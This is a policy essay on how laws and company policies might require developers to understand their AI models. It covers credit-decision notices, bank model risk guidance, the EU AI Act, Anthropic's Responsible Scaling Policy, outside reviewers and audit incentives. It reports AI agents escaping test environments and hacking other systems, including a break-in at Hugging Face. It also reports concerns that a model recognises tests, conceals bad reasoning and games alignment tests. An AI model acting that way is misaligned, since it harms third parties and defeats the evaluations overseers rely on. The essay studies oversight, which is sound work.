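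| Length of residence | 15 | 18 (3) | 22 (7) |

A creditor that gives three reasons and compares the applicant with those who narrowly passed will name income, employment and debts. If it compares the applicant with all applicants instead, it will name employment, income and residence. Both notices comply, but the applicant would know to address the debts only from the first. So the method leaves the creditor some choice, although an examiner could check either calculation in a few minutes.

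Using the official wording does not guarantee compliance. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a lender refused to finance a man's car and told him that his credit references were insufficient, a reason much like one on the checklist of the time. The lender was actually concerned that his credit history was short and that he did not seem to have financed anything so expensive before. A federal appeals court held the notice inadequate.

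The points method works because each factor has its own points. In a machine-learning model, the effect of an applicant's income may depend on hundreds of other inputs, so there may be no separate number to compare. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, addressed this problem in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concluded that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own method is no defence. Creditors could use a separate tool to estimate the reasons afterwards, but only if they could check that the estimates were accurate.

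A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the sample forms. If an algorithm rejected an applicant because of their profession, a lender that ticked "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably break the law, even if that were the nearest box, because it would not be the real reason.

Together the circulars came close to an understanding requirement, because a lender that couldn't explain its model's refusals couldn't use the model. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with 65 other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that nobody had good grounds for relying on guidance that was generally non-binding. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that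 the bureau did not question any document's content or conclusions.

The Act and Regulation B still apply. An applicant can sue a lender that gives false or vague reasons, and a court might well agree with the circulars about algorithms. But lenders no longer have a clear official answer, and the bureau has said it won't prioritize pursuing those who depart from the withdrawn guidance. An agency can withdraw guidance immediately, but normally has to consult the public before amending a regulation. If the drafters of an understanding requirement want "not understanding the model is no defence" to last, they should put it in the binding text.

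### Conceptually sound models

Bank supervisors ask banks to explain a model as a whole rather than its decision about one applicant. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risk of relying on wrong or misused models. Banks were to check each model's conceptual soundness (the quality of its design and the evidence for its methods and variables), monitor the model, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The documentation was to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked, its limitations and its assumptions.

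Examiners applied these expectations bank by bank, without a numerical test, but parts of the guidance came to work much like rules. It recommended reviewing every model at least once a year, which probably led some people to think that banks had to validate every model annually. According to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the OCC had to correct such misreadings. It told community banks that they did not have to validate models every year, and that examiners would not criticise how often they did so if their approach suited their risks. Black observed similar caution among British firms that were unsure what their regulator would accept.

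The agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps conceptual soundness as part of validation. Where it isn't practical to evaluate a model's theoretical construction, a bank can use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with other models. An open standard can easily take in a new kind of evidence, as this one does, but the evidence is optional here, since a bank can compare two models' outputs without looking inside either.

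The replacement is also weaker because it contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. In August, the OCC (2026) announced a joint final rule on such practices, as part of an effort to focus supervision on the most significant risks.

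The OCC's accompanying notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), explains that the guidance excludes generative AI models and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must rely on their own governance to decide what controls such systems need. The agencies promised to request public comments on the subject, but the request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

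Two opinion pieces in American Banker disagreed about the exclusion. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argued that the technology was changing too quickly for any fixed framework and that other rules on what banks do with AI still applied. But the "conceptually sound" standard named no technique that could go out of date, so the agencies could have kept applying it to generative AI while they learned what counted as good evidence.

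By June, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic "Super Intelligence", its new name for AI, taken from an executive order. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection, and it ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could do rather than to the system's sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

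This is sensible, but it does not settle how well a bank should understand an advanced model that can start payments. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of many factors a bank could consider when classifying a use, and notes that a system's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. The law firm also stresses that the framework sets no expectations for banks. Examiners have better questions to ask than they had in April, but there is no agreement on what would count as a satisfactory answer.

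### Sufficiently transparent systems

Of these laws, Article 13 of the AI Act is worded most like an understanding requirement. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's credit or help employers choose whom to hire. The companies that develop these systems (providers) must make the systems' operation "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them (deployers) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. Most providers will judge their own compliance before selling a system, and national authorities can investigate later.

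No court has had to apply Article 13, but a case under it could be hard to decide. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system that gives an applicant a score of 0.12. The instructions define the score as the estimated chance of default. They also give the accuracy of past estimates and the groups of people the system judges less reliably. A loan officer can then interpret the score in the sense of knowing what it means, but still doesn't know why this applicant got 0.12 and not 0.04. Article 13 requires information that helps to explain or interpret outputs only "where applicable", so the provider could reasonably argue that a system with no means of explaining itself has nothing to disclose. The bank could reasonably reply that it can't use a score appropriately without knowing the reasons for it.

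The EU expected technical standards to settle many such questions, because a provider that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards were late. The obligations were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that it delays most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which includes Article 13. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the 2027 date. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, legislators wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements began.

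Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that on 19 October 2026 the European Commission announced the listing of EN 18286, a technical standard on quality management for high-risk AI, in the EU's Official Journal. Quality management concerns how a provider organises and documents its work, so the standard will not specify how much of a score a provider must be able to explain. Outsiders may also struggle to follow how the other standards are developed. In November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

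The EU chose to delay, since it could have enforced "sufficiently transparent" without technical standards. It has enforced "meaningful information" that way since 2018, and CK eventually got an answer. With the AI Act, legislators decided that companies should not have to guess what the law requires. That is fairer to companies, but people assessed by high-risk systems must wait at least sixteen months longer for protection. A legislature that wrote "sufficiently understand" and left the details to technical committees should expect similar pressure to postpone. The committees would also have a harder job, because there is far less agreement about how to show that someone understands a frontier model than about what to put in a manual.

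### One decision and a general-purpose model

A developer could meet all four of these duties and still have little idea whether its model was dangerous. The GDPR right and the American credit rules protect a person facing a single decision, so a bank could comply without learning anything about how its model behaves elsewhere. Article 13 is broader, but it is mainly meant to help a deployer use a system for its intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and the AI Act deals with such models separately.

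The bank guidance covers whole models, but it relies heavily on comparing predictions with results. Suppose a bank makes 100,000 loans and its model predicts that 3 per cent will default. If the model is right and the loans are independent, the bank should see within about a hundred of 3,000 defaults. If it sees 3,300, something is wrong with the model, and the bank can correct it after a fairly modest loss. A developer can't use this method to find a dangerous tendency that hasn't yet affected a model's behaviour.

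Conceptual soundness would be more useful here, since examiners can assess it without waiting for failures, but it is much easier to judge in a credit model than in a language model. An examiner can ask why a scorecard includes income and expect a sensible answer, because people know roughly why borrowers fail to repay. Examiners don't have comparable knowledge of what the internals of a safe language model should look like.

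## Who should decide whether a model is understood well enough?

A bank examiner who doubts a bank's model works for the government and can demand the bank's documents. The people who decide whether a developer understands a frontier AI model well enough to release it usually work for that developer. Outside auditors, regulators or courts could decide instead, but each has weaknesses:

| | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Speed | Power to stop a release |
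|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best available | Complete | None | Days | Complete |
| Outside auditor | Good in places, but teams are small | Whatever the developer or the law allows | Depends on who chooses and pays | Weeks or months | Usually none |
| Regulator | Limited, but can hire experts | Can compel it | Independent of developers, exposed to politics | Months | Yes, if the law grants it |
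| Court | Relies on expert witnesses | Can compel it once a case begins | Strongest | Years | Possible, but rarely used before harm |

A legislature can change several of these entries fairly easily. It can, for example, give auditors a right to examine a model's internals or forbid a release until a regulator approves it, but such rules can't create expertise.

### Sign-off inside the company

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the developer judges itself. Every three to six months, the company's own experts write a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to release or develop models that depend on it. The officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means, and so helps to interpret,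 apply and propose changes to standards such as the "strong argument" it recommends.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report themselves only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models would create most of it anyway. The exception is sensible, since any company in a race could make that argument about almost anything. But it doesn't depend on how well Anthropic understands the model. If the two executives consider the risk low in absolute terms, they can approve the report without the board, even if their evidence is thin.

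A report requires outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge whether its conclusions were right. The redaction condition makes some sense, because anyone can criticise a report that Anthropic publishes in full. But the capability condition leaves a large gap, since a heavily redacted report on a model that could help people make biological weapons wouldn't require outside review unless the model also crossed the AI research threshold.

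The timing also limits what a reviewer can do. Anthropic's executives approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust, and reviewers receive it within a week of the board and trust. Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days, so a reviewer could publish a damning assessment of a model that customers were already using. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, and may later require this.

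About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that an executive hadn't signed a report, but couldn't judge whether the report was any good. A developer could therefore pass every year without understanding its models. Anthropic doesn't explain the restriction. One likely reason is that the procedures are mostly rules, which an ordinary audit firm can check against records, while judging the substance would mean applying the open standard again.

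Anthropic has amended these arrangements since version 3.0, strengthening some checks and weakening others. In April 2026, it let the trust demand an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers, whereas previously the company only had to consult the trust. In July, version 3.4 reduced the required audience for the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic had also promised criticism from "separate internal reviewers" in version 3.0, but now promises only "comprehensive internal feedback". The same two executives still make the final decision.

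A developer does have advantages as a judge. Its staff can run a new experiment on the model the same afternoon a question comes up, and its chief executive can stop a release without asking anyone. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. But a company can also reverse a voluntary pause, and Anthropic has already dropped some of the commitments in earlier versions of its policy.

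### What outside reviewers have found

The RSP sets three criteria for an outside reviewer. Reviewers must have significant experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, including the ways such tests can mislead. They must have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic shouldn't choose a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. They must have no conflict of interest. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people and managers can't be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone there.

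METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has done most of the published reviews. In May 2026, it assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Part of the argument rested on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor, and that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

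METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so the review probably improved the public evidence, but it came too late to affect the release.

If an understanding requirement is worded as "the developer must show," the developer is judged on the evidence, and one who reaches a correct conclusion through a bad argument has failed. An adjudicator with the power to block the model would then have to decide whether to block a model he considered safe. If he let it through, other developers would learn that weak evidence was good enough as long as the adjudicator agreed with the conclusion.

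METR has also questioned whether Anthropic's tests could detect the problems they were meant to find. In a review of the company's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worried that the model might behave differently because it recognised tests. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. It asked for deeper investigation of whether the model could recognise tests and conceal bad reasoning. In a second review of the report, METR (2026) still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible.

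These reviews show that competent outsiders can find defects that a company's own process has missed. However, the reviewers relied heavily on material from Anthropic. In the first review, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts, asked follow-up questions and received more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. This can work well when the developer is honest, but a dishonest developer could leave out an experiment that the reviewer might never know to ask about.

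### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's answer to this problem is to bring evaluators into its offices. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. This access would make it much harder for a developer to hide an experiment with unfavorable results.

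A METR team had already started work at Anthropic in August to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent more than eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

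That uncertainty matters because Anthropic defines its "highly capable" threshold partly in terms of AI doubling the rate of progress. METR's estimate measures something slightly different, and METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, so the estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. But it shows that even well-informed people with unusual access can't always tell whether a developer has crossed a numerical threshold. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, agreed that catastrophic risks were low but said it was plausible that the models had crossed an "early warning threshold". When the evidence is this unclear, whoever decides whether a model has crossed a threshold has a lot of discretion about which requirements apply.

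Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove sensitive details (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster.

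The reason is plausible, and METR could at least state that there were redactions and that they mattered. But readers can't examine the evidence, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. Redaction is sometimes less damaging. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR reported that, apart from a few exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

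The choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as the other main evaluator raises a different concern. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic will pay for the work, though it acknowledges that pooled or government money would be better and says that neither is available yet.

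Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. This condition is reasonable, but it doesn't cover every conflict of interest. A consulting firm like Accenture, which helps its clients use Claude, could lose business if it reported that nobody understood Claude well enough. The RSP's warning about reviewers who depend "entirely" on AI companies wouldn't cover Accenture either, because most of its revenue presumably comes from other work.

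In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that it is not. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it had only about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands. Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, because a bank can't expel a supervisor whose findings it dislikes, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access.

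Gyges's objection about the legal position is right, and it is the most important of these objections. The others are weaker than they look. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in its May review and disclosed in its November assessment how much Anthropic had redacted, so its social ties evidently haven't stopped it from being critical. But the published criticisms don't show whether METR would have been harsher if it didn't need Anthropic's permission to continue.

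### The Gujarat experiment

There is good experimental evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors, though it comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these plants over two years. They randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the normal one. In the reformed system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers returned to a random sample of the plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

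Auditors in the normal system reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. In the reformed system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the reductions came mostly from the worst polluters.

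A simple model shows why the reforms could work. Suppose an auditor has found a failure. If he reports it, he may lose the client, with probability $p$, and with it future business worth $V$. If he conceals it, a second inspector may catch him, with probability $q$, which would cost him $P$. On money alone, he should report the failure when

$$qP>pV$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the future business is worth $10 million, the chance of losing it ($p$) is 50 per cent and being caught costs $20 million. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance that a second inspector catches a false report ($q$) is above 25 per cent. If somebody else assigns and pays the auditor, $p$ is close to zero and even occasional checks are enough. The Gujarat reforms both lowered $p$ and raised $q$. Because the treated plants got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, we can't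 tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from each.

The lesson for AI is fairly clear on who should pay auditors and who should choose them. A government could charge developers a levy, put the money into a common fund and let a public body assign the auditors. Anthropic seems to be thinking along similar lines, since it has promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including who should fund them and how to protect their independence.

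Repeat checks would be much harder to copy in AI audits. A second engineer in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and get the right answer. No instrument measures how well a developer understands its model, so two auditors could honestly disagree, and a regulator couldn't safely punish the first. Randomly assigning auditors would also be difficult with only a handful of qualified teams, particularly if each specialises in one kind of risk.

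Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a law, signed in July, that makes Illinois the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A developer won't be able to refuse an audit altogether, the way it could refuse METR. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and most of the violations went unreported until the researchers changed the auditors' incentives. And if the Illinois auditors check mainly whether a developer has kept to its own safety framework, a developer whose framework contains little about understanding its models will pass easily.

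### Regulators

A regulator can demand evidence and punish a company that refuses to provide it. The European Commission has had both powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

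The AI Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and to request technical access beyond ordinary use. In principle, these experts could examine a model's internals without the developer's invitation. But the Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to get the Commission's approval before release. The Commission has to notice a problem and then act, and by then people may already depend on the model.

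Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission would have the least power over a model while only its developer is using it.

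American proposals would involve the government earlier. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not require a good result, so a developer could cooperate fully, get an alarming result and still release the model unless Congress also gave somebody the power to stop it. The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still, since the companies that signed it only pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

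Legislators who want testing before release usually come under pressure to give the tester a deadline, because companies reasonably fear waiting indefinitely. But if a developer can release its model when the deadline passes, a late tester has in effect approved it. If a proper examination takes 60 days and the law allows 30, the developer only has to wait. It may even gain by answering questions slowly or submitting more evidence than the agency can read. An understaffed agency would approve the most complicated models by default, although these most need attention.

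American chemicals law had this problem for forty years. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, and could normally begin if the agency hadn't acted by then. In 2016 Congress amended the law to require the EPA to decide on each new chemical before production starts. Delays then became common. The US Government Accountability Office (2023) found in *EPA Chemical Reviews* that the EPA finished less than a tenth of these reviews within 90 days between 2017 and 2022.

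Neither default works well without enough qualified staff. For AI, it would help to start the review period only once the developer has supplied everything the tester needs, and to let the tester extend it if it finds something worrying. A legislature should also decide openly what happens when the period ends without a decision, because that choice determines who bears the burden of proof.

Regulators also depend on outsiders for much of their expertise. METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, and works with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Sharing scarce experts is sensible, but it means that an auditor and a regulator may not give independent opinions, since both may be relying on the same few specialists and methods. Expertise also matters for access to models, because legal powers help only if the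 regulator knows what to ask for. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, warns that without deeper access, both governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

### Courts after harm

A court can decide without a testing programme, but normally only after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

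The agents caused this harm during testing, before any release, so a clause that required understanding only "before releasing" a model wouldn't have applied. But a court can consider whatever the company did. It can also order a company to hand over internal messages and experimental results that the company would never have shown a voluntary reviewer. The judge doesn't depend on the company's goodwill or on renewing a contract with it.

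But whether harm was foreseeable is a different question from whether the developer understood its model. OpenAI could have foreseen that capable agents might escape from a weakly secured test without knowing anything about their internal computation. It could also have studied that computation carefully and still had poor security. A judgment against the company might therefore lead developers to build stronger barriers around their tests, which would be valuable, but not to do interpretability research.

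Liability might even discourage such research. If a developer's scientists find a worrying feature in a model and the model later does harm, their report will be the best evidence against the company, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody look. Courts limit the advantage of not looking by asking what a company should have known as well as what it did know. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could say the same about interpretability tools if someone could show that the tools would have revealed the danger, but the evidence for that is weak at present.

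Judges would also have to decide whether to admit the evidence. In American federal courts, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) requires the judge to assess whether an expert's method is reliable. Relevant factors include whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate and how widely experts accept it. An expert who relied on a sparse autoencoder could cite much published research, but not a known error rate for detecting natural flaws. A judge might reasonably exclude such evidence, whichever side offered it.

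Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, explains that lawsuits work well when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, because the threat of paying damages makes them use that knowledge. Lawsuits work badly when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, or could escape being sued. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company worth $500 billion takes a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $5 billion because it can lose at most $500 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $10 billion on preventing the accident, even though doing so would avoid $20 billion of expected harm. A large enough accident might also stop the courts from functioning, in which case nobody could sue the company.

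Courts are also slow, as the Austrian credit-score case showed. A judgment on a frontier model might come too late to affect that model but still change how developers treat later ones.

### How the adjudicator affects the choice of wording

An open standard such as "sufficient understanding" leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it, so its strictness depends heavily on who that is. If a developer's executives apply it, the model passes when they are satisfied, whereas an independent panel with full access may require years of extra research.

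Who decides affects the choice between a rule and a standard. Suppose that developers plan to release twenty models in a year and don't adequately understand four of them. A skilled, independent panel applying an open standard stops three of the four and wrongly delays one of the other sixteen. A planted-flaw test with a fixed pass mark stops two and wrongly delays two. The standard is better on both counts. Now suppose that the developers choose and pay the panel, and as a result it stops none. The test still stops only two of the four, but it is now the better way to catch models that developers don't adequately understand.

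A weak adjudicator therefore strengthens the case for a rule, but only up to a point, because someone who can't judge a developer's explanation may also fail to notice that the developer planted unusually easy flaws or submitted a version of the model altered for the test. The most useful rules for weak adjudicators concern facts they can check without settling any scientific question, such as whether auditors could examine the model's internals, whether a public body chose the auditors, and whether the developer disclosed every audit or only the successful ones. These rules make a lack of understanding harder to hide, though complying with them doesn't prove that anyone understands the model.

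An open standard, by contrast, needs people outside the developers who can judge interpretability evidence, and there probably aren't enough of them. METR's published objections are encouraging but don't settle the matter, because a skilled reviewer can notice a badly designed survey or suspect that a model recognises its tests without being able to judge whether an account of the model's internal computation is complete. To judge that, a reviewer would need to run tools on the model itself, know how those tools fail and recognise what the developer's explanation leaves out. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, thinks that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

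Cotra doubts that auditors have much to verify yet. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could show to be true or false, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests simply because its training taught it to do well on them. In her view, the science doesn't yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying" safety, and researchers can't develop proper safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgements.

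This makes redaction a bigger problem for an open standard than it might appear. Precedent clarifies a vague phrase only if other companies can read what satisfied the adjudicator. If an evaluator announces that a developer's evidence was sufficient but can't reveal most of it, other developers learn only that somebody passed. Independent researchers can't check the reasoning or improve on it, so the number of people able to judge such evidence grows slowly.

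The scarcity is worse because developers employ many of the experts. A developer's researchers could review a competitor's evidence, but they might see commercial secrets and would have an interest in the result. Academics are more independent, but they lack access to the best models and so have fewer chances to learn how to judge them. A regulator that wanted someone both experienced and independent would probably have to hire a researcher away from a developer while offering only a government salary.

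## What happened to AI companies' voluntary safety commitments?

Until governments can hire such people, frontier developers will mostly judge themselves against promises that they wrote and can rewrite. Several have loosened those promises since 2023. If vague wording were the main cause, a drafter could protect an understanding requirement just by making it precise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a good place to check whether vagueness was the main cause, because the company has published nine versions with notes on what changed.

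### From fixed tests to arguments

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted largely of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to protect it with a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

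The duties to test models were much closer to rules. Anthropic had to repeat its tests every three months and leave a sixfold margin, measured in effective training scale, between the models it tested and dangerous ones. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported a few lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some test tasks without first amending the policy, as an ambiguous passage arguably required. Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, because Anthropic had no technique that could predict it with confidence.

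Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and the delay probably improved the late tests. A strict deadline that penalizes careful work is over-inclusive, as rules often are. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a general duty to estimate how further scaling would affect a model.

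Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance. Staff now had to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each danger threshold. According to the log of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this was because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This is a reasonable argument for using a standard in a fast-moving science. But an outsider who could once have checked whether Anthropic ran the listed tests on time now has to judge whether its argument is good.

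Two amendments in 2025 loosened fairly specific promises. In March, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. Without this change, it would have had to define the tests for ASL-4 by about May, when it activated ASL-3 safeguards for some models.

Also in May, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement for ASL-3. Previously it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people its security had to stop. Now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model anyway, and that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it through jailbreaks. Vague wording can't explain this change, because the original exclusion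 was clear.

### The promise to pause

The biggest change concerned what Anthropic would do if it couldn't make a model safe enough. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Most readers would take this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it had to.

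*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the history of an exception that was always in the policy. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In 2024 it broadened this escape clause, which sat in a footnote. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

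Careless competitors are not unusual in a race, so the 2024 exception could have applied in the situation where people most wanted Anthropic to stop. All the stronger promises were therefore conditional, but the condition appeared only in a footnote.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) removed the language that implied a pause. It also stopped listing the controls that future models would need and asked developers for "strong arguments" instead. Anthropic's own plan for more capable models had included protection against theft by state-level attackers, roughly what the think tank RAND calls Security Level 4. Version 3.0 includes that protection only as a recommendation to the whole industry.

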